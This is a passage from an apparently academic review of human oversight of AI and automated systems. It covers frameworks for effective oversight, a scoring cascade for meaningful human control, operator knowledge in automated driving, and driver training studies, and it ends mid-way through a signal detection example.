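Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that can affect the four conditions and group them into technical design, the individual and the environment. In the table below, a plus sign marks a factor that usually helps and a minus sign marks one that usually hinders.

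| Factor | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical design* | | | | |
| Intervention options | + | | | |
| Adaptable system | + | + | | |
| Understandable system | | + | | |
| Interpretable inputs and outputs | | + | | |
| Preselection of outputs to review | | + | | |
| *Individual* | | | | |
| Training | + | + | + | + |
| Domain expertise | + | + | | |
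| Conscientiousness | | + | + | + |
| Exhaustion | | − | − | − |
| Motivation | | + | + | + |
| Automation bias | | − | − | − |
| *Environment* | | | | |
| Adequate job design | | + | + | + |
| Role conflicts | | | | − |
| Independent thinking | | + | | |
| Accountability | | + | + | + or − |
| Time pressure | − | − | | |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when a machine is usually right, because operators then have good reason to pay attention to something else. Independent thinking means that operators form their own view without being influenced by the machine's answer, for instance by seeing it only afterwards. Accountability has a mixed effect on intentions. Operators may be more careful if they have to explain their decisions, but they may stop overriding the machine if they have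 to file a report each time.

Training is the only factor that helps with all four conditions. None of the technical features affects self-control or fitting intentions, so a company that only buys a better interface may not improve either. The table is less useful for diagnosing a failure, because every factor that affects self-control also affects epistemic access and fitting intentions. For example, finding that an operator is exhausted does not show which of the three has failed.

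The plus and minus signs are informed judgements. Sterz and colleagues say that some depend on context and others need considerable empirical research. According to *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025), researchers have studied self-control and willingness to fit the role far less than the technical and organisational side of oversight.

One recent field study suggests that the table lacks a connection. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*) followed eight tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. This feedback led to only one change to the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first.

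The tutors found the work repetitive and were unsure whether their feedback mattered. A redesigned interface helped in some ways. For example, a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating, but they were still unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues concluded that the problem was the oversight arrangement, which gave tutors no way to see what their feedback achieved.

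In the table, intervention options affect only causal power. The tutors' experience suggests that these options may also affect motivation, because people lose interest in a job that seems to change nothing. With only eight tutors and no measure of how many errors they caught, this evidence justifies investigating the connection but does not prove it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions from overseeing badly, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

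### A reviewer of hiring recommendations

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting oversight and tries it on a hiring system. Applicants record video interviews, and software transcribes their answers and scores their suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower the score. A hiring manager reviews the scores and decides whom to invite. Suppose a well-qualified applicant with a strong accent and a cheap microphone gets 41%.

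The manager has causal power if they can ignore the score and invite the applicant. If the company has already automatically rejected everyone who scored below 50%, the "ignore" button doesn't give the manager a real choice about those applicants.

For epistemic access, the manager must realise that this score may be wrong. In the example, a tool warns about poor sound and transcription errors. The manager must also know that such errors lower scores, and be able to judge the interview without the software. The manager cannot tell from one interview whether the system treats a whole group unfairly, so a technician monitors results across applicants. People often miss such bias. In an experiment cited in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), about 60% of people exposed to a biased hiring algorithm did not recognise the bias even when prompted to look for it.

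The self-control condition may not be met if this is the manager's 180th video of the day. The manager still has the authority and expertise to correct the score, and still wants to be fair, but can no longer concentrate.

The manager may find it difficult to have fitting intentions because a recruiter must fill the post quickly with the best candidate, while an overseer must prevent unfairness, and the manager is both. Sterz and colleagues point out that these aims conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite extra applicants who look less suitable.

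In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) suggest two remedies for such conflicts. The company can add an independent overseer at a higher level, or design the software to show when the manager's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

Requiring a human to approve every rejection would not be enough, because Baum and Laux do not count routine approval as oversight. Responsibility can also become diffuse between two designated overseers, a risk Gaube and colleagues noticed when they filled in their template for the hiring system. Each overseer might meet all four conditions but leave the doubtful cases to the other. The definition applies to one person at a time, so it can miss this failure.

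Real recruitment data show why good results do not prove that the conditions hold. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs on Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could check a list of AI recommendations before searching for candidates themselves. The AI's lists were the least fair by gender, recruiters who worked without them produced fairer ones, and recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched produced the fairest.

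Kaya and Bogers say that this workflow fits the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, but they did not measure each condition separately. Recruiters chose which jobs to use the recommendations for, so differences between jobs may explain part of the result. The portal also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters may have made the lists fairer without knowing it. In that case, the outcome would be good, but the recruiters would have lacked epistemic access to the risk.

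### How much is enough?

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Calling an operator "effective" means that they are effective *enough* for the context. The paper provides neither a threshold for what is enough nor a scale for measuring it. The framework therefore cannot be used to determine whether noticing six out of ten faulty scores is sufficient for the hiring manager, or to rank a well-informed manager with little authority against a poorly informed one with a lot.

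Sterz and colleagues call this vagueness "an essential feature" because different jobs need different amounts of power and knowledge. They are right that a single threshold would make little sense. An operator beside a factory robot may need to stop it within a fraction of a second, while a reviewer of university applications can take an afternoon. But these differences are a reason to set a threshold for each context rather than to set none. Later in the paper, they list vagueness as a limitation and recommend involving people who know the task well.

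Because the framework sets no threshold, it is better at rejecting arrangements than at approving them. It can rule out a stop button that doesn't work, since that fails any standard, but deciding whether two seconds is enough time for an operator to use a working button requires a standard from outside the framework.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) consider how an assessor might test human oversight. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum also worked on the four conditions. A checklist could ask whether there is a stop button and whether the operator has had training. Checklists are cheap, but ineffective oversight could pass. Researchers could instead watch operators at work and record whether they notice errors and correct them accurately. Such tests provide real evidence, but they are expensive, their results may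 not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat them as software and staff change.

Some goals also lack an agreed right answer. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and that a company could afterwards defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and many of its high-risk duties take effect on 2 December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

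Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions but judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe, which an assessor can in principle measure. An assessor could reach different conclusions about the same operator under the two approaches. An operator who meets all four conditions while watching a faultless machine prevents no harm, while one who overrides decisions at random might prevent some by luck. To measure results, an assessor also needs to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the operator, which is difficult when accidents are rare. Gaube and colleagues define the goal of oversight as "sufficiently mitigating risks", so someone still has to decide how much is sufficient. Baum and Laux, who require oversight to reduce risks "substantially", concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

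## Scoring whether a capable and informed person is in control

The four conditions for effective oversight have no scoring scale. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have built one for a related idea, the tracing condition, which requires some person behind an autonomous system to understand both the machine and their own responsibility for it. Their table, the evaluation cascade, turns ratings of the people involved into a single score, such as 2 out of 5. The arithmetic is simple, but the score can be high even when the condition is not met.

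### What tracing requires

Moral philosophers use "tracing" to mean the argument that a drunk operator is responsible for an accident because they earlier decided to drink. That argument involves one person at two different times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to several people and a machine, so that responsibility for what the machine does may trace back to an operator, a commander or a designer.

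They took the details from Fischer and Ravizza's account of what makes a decision process a person's own. The person must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to those effects, and must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they knew it was random when they chose to rely on it.

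The version for machines requires one person who understands what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and who also recognizes that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Being "in the position to understand" is enough, so a commander who has the manual but has not read it seems to qualify. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide whom to blame, but having an unread manual does not help the commander control the weapon.

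In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) divide the first requirement into practical skill (know-how) and theoretical knowledge (know-that). The more a person has of each, the more meaningfully they are in control. The delivery robot's supervisor has know-how if they can stop the robot and send it another way, and know-that if they know, for example, that its cameras work badly in low sun. To meet the remaining requirement, they must realise that if the robot knocks someone over, people may fairly ask why nobody stopped it.

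These requirements can be demanding. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, listed six things a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. They include whether the weapon can obey the law of war where it is being sent, whether the general's staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who cite the list, doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures tell them to. Commanders may also feel less responsible for decisions they leave to a computer.

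The tracing condition covers knowledge and part of ability, but it does not require what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, fully meets the condition. The separate tracking condition covers whether the machine responds to anyone's intentions.

### From ratings to a score

The evaluation cascade rates four aspects of a system:

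- A: the exertion of operational control
- B: the involvement of a human
- C: a person's ability to understand and use the system
- D: a person's understanding of their moral responsibility for it

Only C and D come from the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and colleagues include A because control requires something to operate the vehicle, and B because *human* control requires a human.

An assessor gives each potential agent a score for each aspect on a six-point scale, which presumably runs from 0 to 5 because the published scores are "out of 5". The rest is mechanical:

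1. For each aspect, take the highest score among the human agents.
2. Compare the results for A and B, and keep the lower one.
3. Compare that figure with the result for C, and again keep the lower one.
4. Do the same with D. The figure that remains is the final score.

In one line, the rule is:

S = min over aspects of (max over agents of the score)

The maximum reflects the idea that if one person performs an aspect perfectly, it matters less that others do not. The minimum prevents a strong aspect from making up for a weak one. Because the final score is the lowest of the four numbers, the order of the aspects affects only the intermediate figures, which an assessor can use to see where the score first drops.

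### The dual-mode vehicle

The published example is a dual-mode vehicle, which either a person or software can drive.

| Aspect | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A: operational control | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 |
| C: understanding and use of the system | 2 |
| D: understanding of moral responsibility | 2 |
| **Final score** | **2** |

It was fairly easy to establish who or what was operating the vehicle. Scores were low on whether anyone has a far-reaching understanding of how the system works in practice, and on whether anyone recognises their own moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and colleagues take the result as a sign that vehicle designers still have much work to do.

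It is unclear whether the 5 and the 4 are scores for a human or a machine. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe them as scores for the "ADCS", the automated driving control system, but their procedure takes the highest score among human agents. If only humans count, a car that never needs a driver scores 0 for operational control and therefore 0 overall, however well its designers understand it. That contradicts the theory, which allows meaningful human control without a human steering. If machines count too, the driverless car can score well, but it is unclear how a machine could earn a 4 for human involvement. Perhaps "ADCS" is loose shorthand for the whole vehicle.

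The 2 for moral responsibility is also ambiguous. C has already lowered the running score to 2, so the figure carried forward from D cannot be higher than 2. If the published 2 is this carried figure, the assessors might have given somebody a 5 for moral awareness. A manufacturer would know from the result that it had to improve people's understanding of the system, but not whether it also had to make anyone feel more responsible.

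The original table might settle the matter, but it is hard to find because the 2022 paper seems to credit the wrong source. It attributes the table and the example to "Calvert et al., 2019", and the only work in its bibliography that fits is *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*. That paper has three tables, which describe three crashes, list who might control a car at each level of automation, and set out a gap in control during an emergency. None of them is the cascade, and the paper's verdicts on tracing are either yes or no.

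The likelier source is *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (2019), by Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, which the 2022 bibliography dates to 2020. Its abstract describes an approach to putting meaningful human control into practice, with four example applications, but does not name the cascade, so this attribution is only probable. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (2021), by Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, cites it among the works that developed the theory in detail, and mentions proposals to make the theory's requirements more "objectively quantifiable".

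### When the highest scores belong to different people

A hypothetical case shows what can go wrong. A driver does all the steering and accepts responsibility for the car but knows almost nothing about what its software can do. The designer understands the software thoroughly and also accepts responsibility, but is asleep at home while the car is on the road.

| Person | A | B | C | D | Own lowest score |
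|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Designer | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Highest for each aspect | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |

The cascade gives this arrangement the maximum score of 5, though neither person scores above 1 on their weakest aspect. If the software starts to steer towards a barrier, the person at the wheel may not realise that the software cannot detect it, and the person who could have explained this is not in the car.

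Strictly speaking, however, the case meets the tracing condition. The designer has both expertise and moral awareness, and the condition allows the person who has both to be a designer. But nobody can apply that expertise in time to control the car. The score of 5 therefore does not prove that somebody can control the car from moment to moment, because meeting the tracing condition does not guarantee such control.

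Changing one score would break the condition. Suppose the designer regards any accident as the driver's problem and so scores 1 instead of 5 for moral responsibility. The driver still scores 5 for that aspect, so the cascade still gives 5. But only the designer understands the system, so now nobody both understands it and feels responsible for it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discussed such a case in 2018, before the cascade existed. The programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding "at the same time", so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that "no agent satisfies the tracing condition" and that this leaves a responsibility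 gap. An assessor who combined the programmers' score for understanding with the commanders' score for awareness would miss the gap.

The same split appears in the *Gaps* paper's analysis of real crashes. Calvert and colleagues thought the drivers could be expected to know they might be held responsible, but doubted that drivers could properly judge the system or their own ability to react. The manufacturers understood that their cars could not cope with every situation, but many had used disclaimers to shield themselves from blame. Calvert and colleagues concluded that neither group met the tracing condition, although the cascade could have given the same people a high score.

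There is a simple repair. The assessor takes the lower of each person's scores for C and D, and then uses the best result that any one person achieves:

S = min of (highest A, highest B, max over agents of the lower of C and D)

A stricter rule would require one person to do well on all four aspects. The three rules give different answers for the two versions of the invented case.

| Case | Published rule | C and D in one person | All four in one person |
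|---|---|---|---|
| Designer accepts responsibility | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Designer does not accept responsibility | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The middle rule follows the tracing condition most closely. The strictest rule is too demanding because it would fail any car whose only expert was not also operating it, and the theory was meant to allow for such cars.

The published rule never gives a lower score than either alternative, because it combines the highest scores for each aspect, even when they come from different people, and no one's own score for an aspect can exceed the highest. The 2022 paper does not give each person's scores separately for the dual-mode vehicle, but the repaired score could not be more than 2.

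### Sharing control between several people

A defender of the cascade could reply that it is meant to combine people's scores, because nobody knows everything about a modern machine. An airline pilot, for example, relies on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff, and it would be odd to say that the plane was out of control because no single person could do all their jobs. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) support this view in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, where they write that the conditions for meaningful human control concern "certain capacities of the system as a whole" and do not depend on whether a particular person performs a particular task.

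Santoni de Sio and colleagues likewise accept that several people may be in control to different extents. This is a good answer to the strictest rule, but it does not rescue the published one, because the same passage requires at least one agent to have both sufficient technical expertise and moral awareness. They leave open whether the system must track that same agent's reasons. One person may therefore satisfy tracing while another satisfies tracking, but two people cannot satisfy tracing if one has only the expertise and the other only the moral awareness.

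The theory's supporters could revise it to allow a team to share knowledge and responsibility, as some teams do successfully. A programmer who warns a commander about a weapon's limits may do more good than one who feels guilty in private. But a revised condition would have to cover whether the knowledge reaches the person who needs it, and no aspect of the cascade does.

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why it matters that the person in control also understands the system. Calvert and colleagues list among the causes that the pilots did not understand a new automatic control system and had not known that the plane had it. An assessor who combined the designers' understanding with the pilots' control of the plane would have missed this failure.

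Truck platoons raise the problem in a milder form. In a platoon, several trucks drive very close together, and a wireless link lets the following trucks copy the first one's changes of speed. According to Calvert and colleagues, the leading driver may carry responsibility for the whole platoon, while the drivers behind have a restricted view of the road. A camera on the first truck could show them what lies ahead. If an assessor used the leading driver's score for every truck, the platoon would get the same result whether or not the camera worked.

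Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer part of a solution in their discussion of pilots. They say operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone else check, and designers should make this reasonably easy. An assessor could turn that duty into a fifth aspect by asking how well each person's knowledge reaches the others. A score of 5 would then be more believable, because the assessor would have examined the connections between people as well as the people themselves.

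### How much the numbers can bear

Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the ratings subjective and the table a "compressed concept version" that engineers and policy makers can refine. The scores therefore depend on how an assessor decides between, say, a 2 and a 3 for someone's understanding of their moral responsibility. An engineer might look for a signed statement of duties, while a psychologist might interview the person.

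Such scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without showing how far apart they are. A minimum or maximum suits them better than an average, because an average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. For the same reason, the dual-mode vehicle's 2 out of 5 does not mean that people had 40% of full control, or twice as much as with a score of 1.

Taking the minimum still assumes that scores for different aspects are comparable, so that a 3 for moral awareness is worse than a 4 for operational control. It is not obvious what that comparison means. If an assessor marks moral awareness harshly and everything else generously, the final score may reflect the harsh marking more than anything about the car.

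Taking the minimum also hides differences between systems. A system with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2 gets the same result as one with 2 for everything, and raising human involvement from 2 to 4 in the second system would not change its final score. The minimum is sensible for a safety check, since good brakes do not make up for a broken steering wheel, but it measures progress poorly. Publishing every person's score for every aspect would solve most of this problem and let readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

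Another weakness is that the score depends on how many people the assessor includes. Adding a person can raise the score but never lower it, so a company could raise it by listing an expert consultant, without changing the car.

Random errors make this worse. Suppose that everyone deserves a 3 for every aspect, but the assessor is equally likely to write down 2, 3 or 4, independently each time. With one person on the list, the final score would be 2 about 80% of the time, because a single 2 among the four ratings lowers the score to 2. With ten people, it would be 4 about 93% of the time, because at least one person would usually get a 4 for each aspect. Any comparison between two vehicles should therefore start with an agreed list of roles.

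Nobody can say how large the real errors are without comparing assessors, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues report no such test. They acknowledge that most applications of their wider framework have been desk research and simulations, and call for experiments and field trials on responsibility gaps. The researchers who tested Hollnagel's modes of control did have a second person code some of the recordings. Similarly, several assessors could score the same vehicle separately, using the same evidence and the same list of people, and then compare their ratings for each aspect. Comparing only the final scores could hide disagreements, since two assessors might both arrive at a 2 for different reasons.

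Even if the scores were reliable, it would still be unclear what a 5 means. In the propositions accompanying the Delft doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) argues that meaningful human control is a principle that should guide design, "not an end-state". On that view, the cascade is better suited to finding a design's weakest aspect than to certifying that a car is finished.

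George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, still describe methods for evaluating meaningful human control as underdeveloped. They take a different approach and ask the drivers. In a driving simulator, 24 people shared the steering with software that headed towards a motorcyclist without warning in every automated run. After each run, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, understood the car's behaviour well enough and felt responsible for the driving. These questions are close to aspects A, C and D of the cascade.

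A driver can feel well informed and be wrong, so George and colleagues also recorded what each driver did and compared it with the ratings. The cascade has no such check. However, their method covers only the driver, so it cannot show whether a designer understands the system or accepts responsibility for it. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the university's community. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for the method rather than general findings about drivers.

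## What operators must know, and whether knowing helps

The operator of an autonomous system needs to know several things about it. The test car in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) illustrates three kinds of knowledge. The car seemed to drive itself in traffic jams, but a hidden human was driving.

Participants needed to know the system's present state, which a tablet in the car showed by turning blue when the automation was on and white when the participant was in charge. They also needed to know the system's rules and limits. For example, the automation kept to the main road whatever the navigation app showed, so it would never take an exit. Finally, they needed to know how they could intervene, such as by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel to take back control.

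A driver may not know the automation's present state, its limits, or how to intervene. Someone who misreads the tablet may let go of the wheel while the automation is off. Someone who doesn't know the automation's limits at exits will miss the turning, and someone who has forgotten the buttons may see the turning coming but be unable to take it. All three kinds of knowledge are part of the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require. A better display can show the present state, but drivers usually have to learn the limits and interventions beforehand.

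### What a display lets an operator know

*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) uses formal logic to work out what an operator can know from a display. In one example, an aeroplane's wheels take time to move, and landing is safe only when they have locked in the down position. To save money, the designer fitted only a "wheels up" light, reasoning that the wheels are always either up or down.

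| Wheels | "Wheels up" light | Safe to land? |
|---|---|---|
| Folded up | On | No |
| Moving | Off | No |
| Locked down | Off | Yes |

When the light is off, the pilot cannot tell whether the wheels are moving or locked. In the standard logic of knowledge, an operator knows a fact only if it is true in every possible situation that would give the operator the same information. In symbols, with *s* and *t* standing for situations:

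K(p) holds in s if and only if p is true in every t that gives the operator the same information as s.

The pilot therefore does not know that the wheels have locked, even when they have. A pilot who assumes they have locked and lands safely is lucky.

Training cannot solve this problem if the pilot can rely only on the light, because any rule the pilot learns will give the same answer in both situations. A pilot with a watch could learn how long the wheels normally take and wait that long after the light goes out, but this works only if the wheels never jam halfway. A separate "locked down" light would be better.

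The standard definition is too generous to humans because it credits them with every logical consequence of what they know. By that definition, a chess player would know the result of a game after the first move. It also leaves no room for false beliefs, since only true facts can count as known. Moses and Shamo therefore add a more limited kind of knowledge with three tiers:

1. Explicit knowledge is what the operator reads from the display, such as a speed of 40 mph.
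2. Automatic knowledge is what the operator sees at once from those readings, for example that 40 is more than the limit of 25.
3. Deduced knowledge comes from applying rules that the operator has learned, such as that speeding can lead to a fine.

The operator can apply the learned rules only once, and cannot use the conclusions to draw further conclusions. This limit is a crude way to represent someone with little time to think.

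Moses and Shamo then set two tests for an operator's knowledge. It is *sound* if everything the operator concludes is true, and *adequate* if they also recognise every unacceptable state of the system. Without the soundness requirement, an operator who always believed that something was wrong would count as having adequate knowledge, because they would never miss a fault.

There is a proof that if a real operator's knowledge is sound, an ideal reasoner with the same information would know everything the operator knows. So if the ideal reasoner could not detect a dangerous state, no real operator could reliably detect it. A designer can therefore prove that a display is inadequate without testing it on anybody. This method cannot prove that a display is adequate, because a tired operator may miss something an ideal reasoner would notice.

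Moses and Shamo applied the method to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator corrected the treatment values so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine delivered a dose based on the old ones.

The screen looked the same as it would have if the machine had accepted the correction. Even a careful operator could not have told the difference, so the design made adequate knowledge impossible. Moses and Shamo propose showing the operator whether the machine has processed the new values.

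The method assumes that operators notice and understand the display, and that their deductions take no time. Moses and Shamo accept that adding an indicator for every important fact would be impractical. Their model covers interventions in less detail than states and rules. A pilot in the model can conclude that the plane must abandon its landing, but the model does not test whether the pilot can carry out the manoeuvre. They leave it to later research to reason about what would happen if the operator acted differently.

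### How many skills and rules a driver needs

In 1983, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided human behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour is practised and needs no conscious attention, like an experienced driver's gear changes. In rule-based behaviour, a person consciously follows a stored rule or procedure, such as giving way at a junction. In knowledge-based behaviour, a person has to work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, such as a driver's first skid. The term "knowledge-based" is confusing, since people behave this way when they don't have a ready answer.

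Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, counted the skills, rules and knowledge-based behaviours a driver needs at each SAE level. Their baseline was someone who had just passed a European driving test and was driving an ordinary car. They took 128 skills from a European working group's guidance on driving tests and 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. No standard list of knowledge-based behaviours existed, so they collected 65, including handling oversteer and driving defensively, from descriptions of advanced driving courses.

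For levels 1 and 2, they examined eight driver assistance systems and worked out which behaviours each one took over or added. They found little relevant research on the higher levels and relied more on reasoning from SAE's definitions.

| SAE level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge-based behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 127 to 114 | 255 to 250 | 65 to 81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
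| 3 | 114 to 43 | 250 to 66 | 81 to 34, uncertain |
| 4 | 40 to 0, uncertain | 51 to 29, uncertain | 0 or more, uncertain |
| 5 | 39 to 0, uncertain | 29 to 0, uncertain | 0, uncertain |

The ranges reflect differences between systems at the same level. A driver whose level 3 system works only in traffic jams still needs all 114 skills, while a driver whose system works almost everywhere needs 43, such as checking the tyres and the oil. With the second system, 66 rules apply to the driver, or 69 if the car has an accident.

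With partial automation (level 2), a driver needs 14 fewer skills and four fewer rules than at level 0, but 16 more knowledge-based behaviours. These include understanding how the car and driver share the work, and knowing when it is safe to do something else. Heikoop and colleagues also point out that automation first takes over tasks that people already do well, such as keeping a steady speed, and leaves them with harder ones.

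The main mismatch is at level 3. While the most capable level 3 system is driving, the person uses only 43 skills, but must be ready to take over and drive as if the car had no automation, which requires all 128. The person doesn't practice the other 85 while the system drives, and most of those are for handling a car in traffic. Heikoop and colleagues expect unused skills and rules to decay until the driver has to think them through, as in any unfamiliar situation. They conclude that relying on the human as a fallback "appears to be misplaced".

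The counts make the problem easy to see but do not measure how serious it is, because a rule about loading luggage counts as much as a rule about giving way. The totals also depend on how the researchers divide up behaviour. In an earlier version, *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018) counted 64 knowledge-based behaviours in four categories. The 2019 version added a category for the driver's own behaviour and had a total of 65.

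More importantly, the framework covers what drivers need during a journey, not what they can still do after months of automated driving. Heikoop and colleagues had not tested it on drivers. Its largest mismatch is for a car that could drive itself almost everywhere, while the level 3 cars of the time worked only in narrow conditions such as traffic jams. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, some manufacturers have recently paused their level 3 systems because of high costs, low demand and those narrow conditions.

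### What driving examiners think drivers need

In September 2018, eleven Dutch driving examiners discussed automated cars for about two hours, as reported in *A practitioner’s View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020). All eleven agreed that manufacturers were introducing driver assistance without teaching people how to use it. They did not blame drivers, who often did not know what their cars could do. One example was a driver who forgets to switch off adaptive cruise control when leaving a motorway. If heavy traffic had been holding the car back, it may speed up on the exit road.

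The examiners also agreed that drivers should not have to monitor automation. Monitoring is part of an examiner's job, and they found it very demanding even after extensive training. They recommended removing levels 3 and 4, but their objection applies better to level 2, since levels 3 and 4 do not require anyone to watch the road.

The participants disagreed about how drivers could learn to predict the automation. Some thought step-by-step lessons could teach them. Others thought the automation's decisions were too opaque for that, so drivers would have to learn from repeated experience. Participants also disagreed about whether someone who lost basic driving skills would lose the harder ones too. These are informed opinions from one meeting, which Heikoop and colleagues reconstructed from minutes and the lead author's memory.

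Bazilinskyy and colleagues watched a similar group use automation on real roads. Their eight participants were assessors who train new driving examiners. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. They could look away from the road while the automation was on, and the researchers asked them to say what they were thinking.

The drivers mostly kept watching anyway. They stayed physically ready to drive and sometimes wanted to step in early to keep traffic flowing. When the car asked for help, they checked their surroundings immediately and wanted to know why it was asking. But an explanation may not improve what a driver does next. In simulators, explaining the reason for a request has made drivers feel safer without improving their take-overs.

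The assessors may have kept watching because it is their job, and their drives were too short to show whether they would have stopped after a month. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used the assessors as a benchmark for what a licensing authority would want to see. An authority that adopted this benchmark would require continuous attention from level 3 drivers, although the main attraction of level 3 is being free to look away.

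### Does information improve take-over decisions?

Owner's manuals are the main way for drivers to learn about automated functions. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019), in *Should I take over?*, tested whether this kind of information helps. They showed 28 people videos of a partially automated car in city traffic, projected around a driving simulator. Only one of the two groups received a description of what the system could and could not do. Participants pressed a button when they thought the car could no longer cope.

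The information did not appear to help the informed group make the right decision, even though the researchers had used the same descriptions to decide which situations required a take-over. With only 28 people, however, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The information might work better if drivers received it when they needed it. In *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020) gave 19 people a brochure to read for ten minutes. Another 19 got the same facts from a spoken tutor with pictures on the windscreen. The tutor commented on each driver's choices and gave reminders at relevant moments, but it never told anyone to take over. As fog approached, for example, it said the car's cameras worked badly in fog.

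All participants drove in a simulator with level 2 automation and had to switch it off whenever it could not handle the situation. The tutor was active only in the first of three sessions, and 22 participants returned two weeks later for the third.

| | Brochure group | Tutor group |
|---|---|---|
| *First session, tutor active* | | |
| Left automation on when unsafe | 27 of 95 (28%) | 13 of 95 (14%) |
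| *Third session, two weeks later* | | |
| Left automation on when unsafe | 6 of 44 (14%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |
| Drove manually when unnecessary | 7 of 44 (16%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |

In the first session, the tutor halved the rate of the more dangerous mistake. That may reflect timely reminders more than any lasting improvement in understanding. By the third session, the two groups made a similar number of mistakes, 13 with the brochure and 17 with the tutor, but the tutor group missed fewer dangers and took over unnecessarily more often. The tutor group also crashed less in every session, although the differences were too small to rule out chance.

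Boelhouwer and colleagues deliberately left out a written knowledge test. In their earlier research, a good score on such a test had not predicted how people would use the automation. A licensing authority that tested automated driving only with written questions might therefore pass drivers who know a system's limits but do not recognise them on the road.

### Noticing a fault and being ready to act

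Signal detection theory can help show whether the tutored drivers were better at recognising danger after two weeks or just quicker to distrust the car. Counting mistakes cannot distinguish between the two. Gaube and colleagues recommend treating the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which an overseer searches for cues that something is wrong.

The theory uses two rates. The hit rate is the proportion of faulty cases in which the person acts, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of sound cases in which the person acts. From these come two measures:

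d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells faulty cases from sound ones, and is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person needs before acting, and is positive for someone reluctant to act and negative for someone ready to act. The formulas assume that the evidence varies by the same amount in faulty and sound cases.

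Suppose a day-shift inspector and a night-shift inspector check reports written by an AI system. Fifty of every 1,000 reports contain an error.

| | Day inspector | Night inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 50% |
| False alarms | 20% | 5% |
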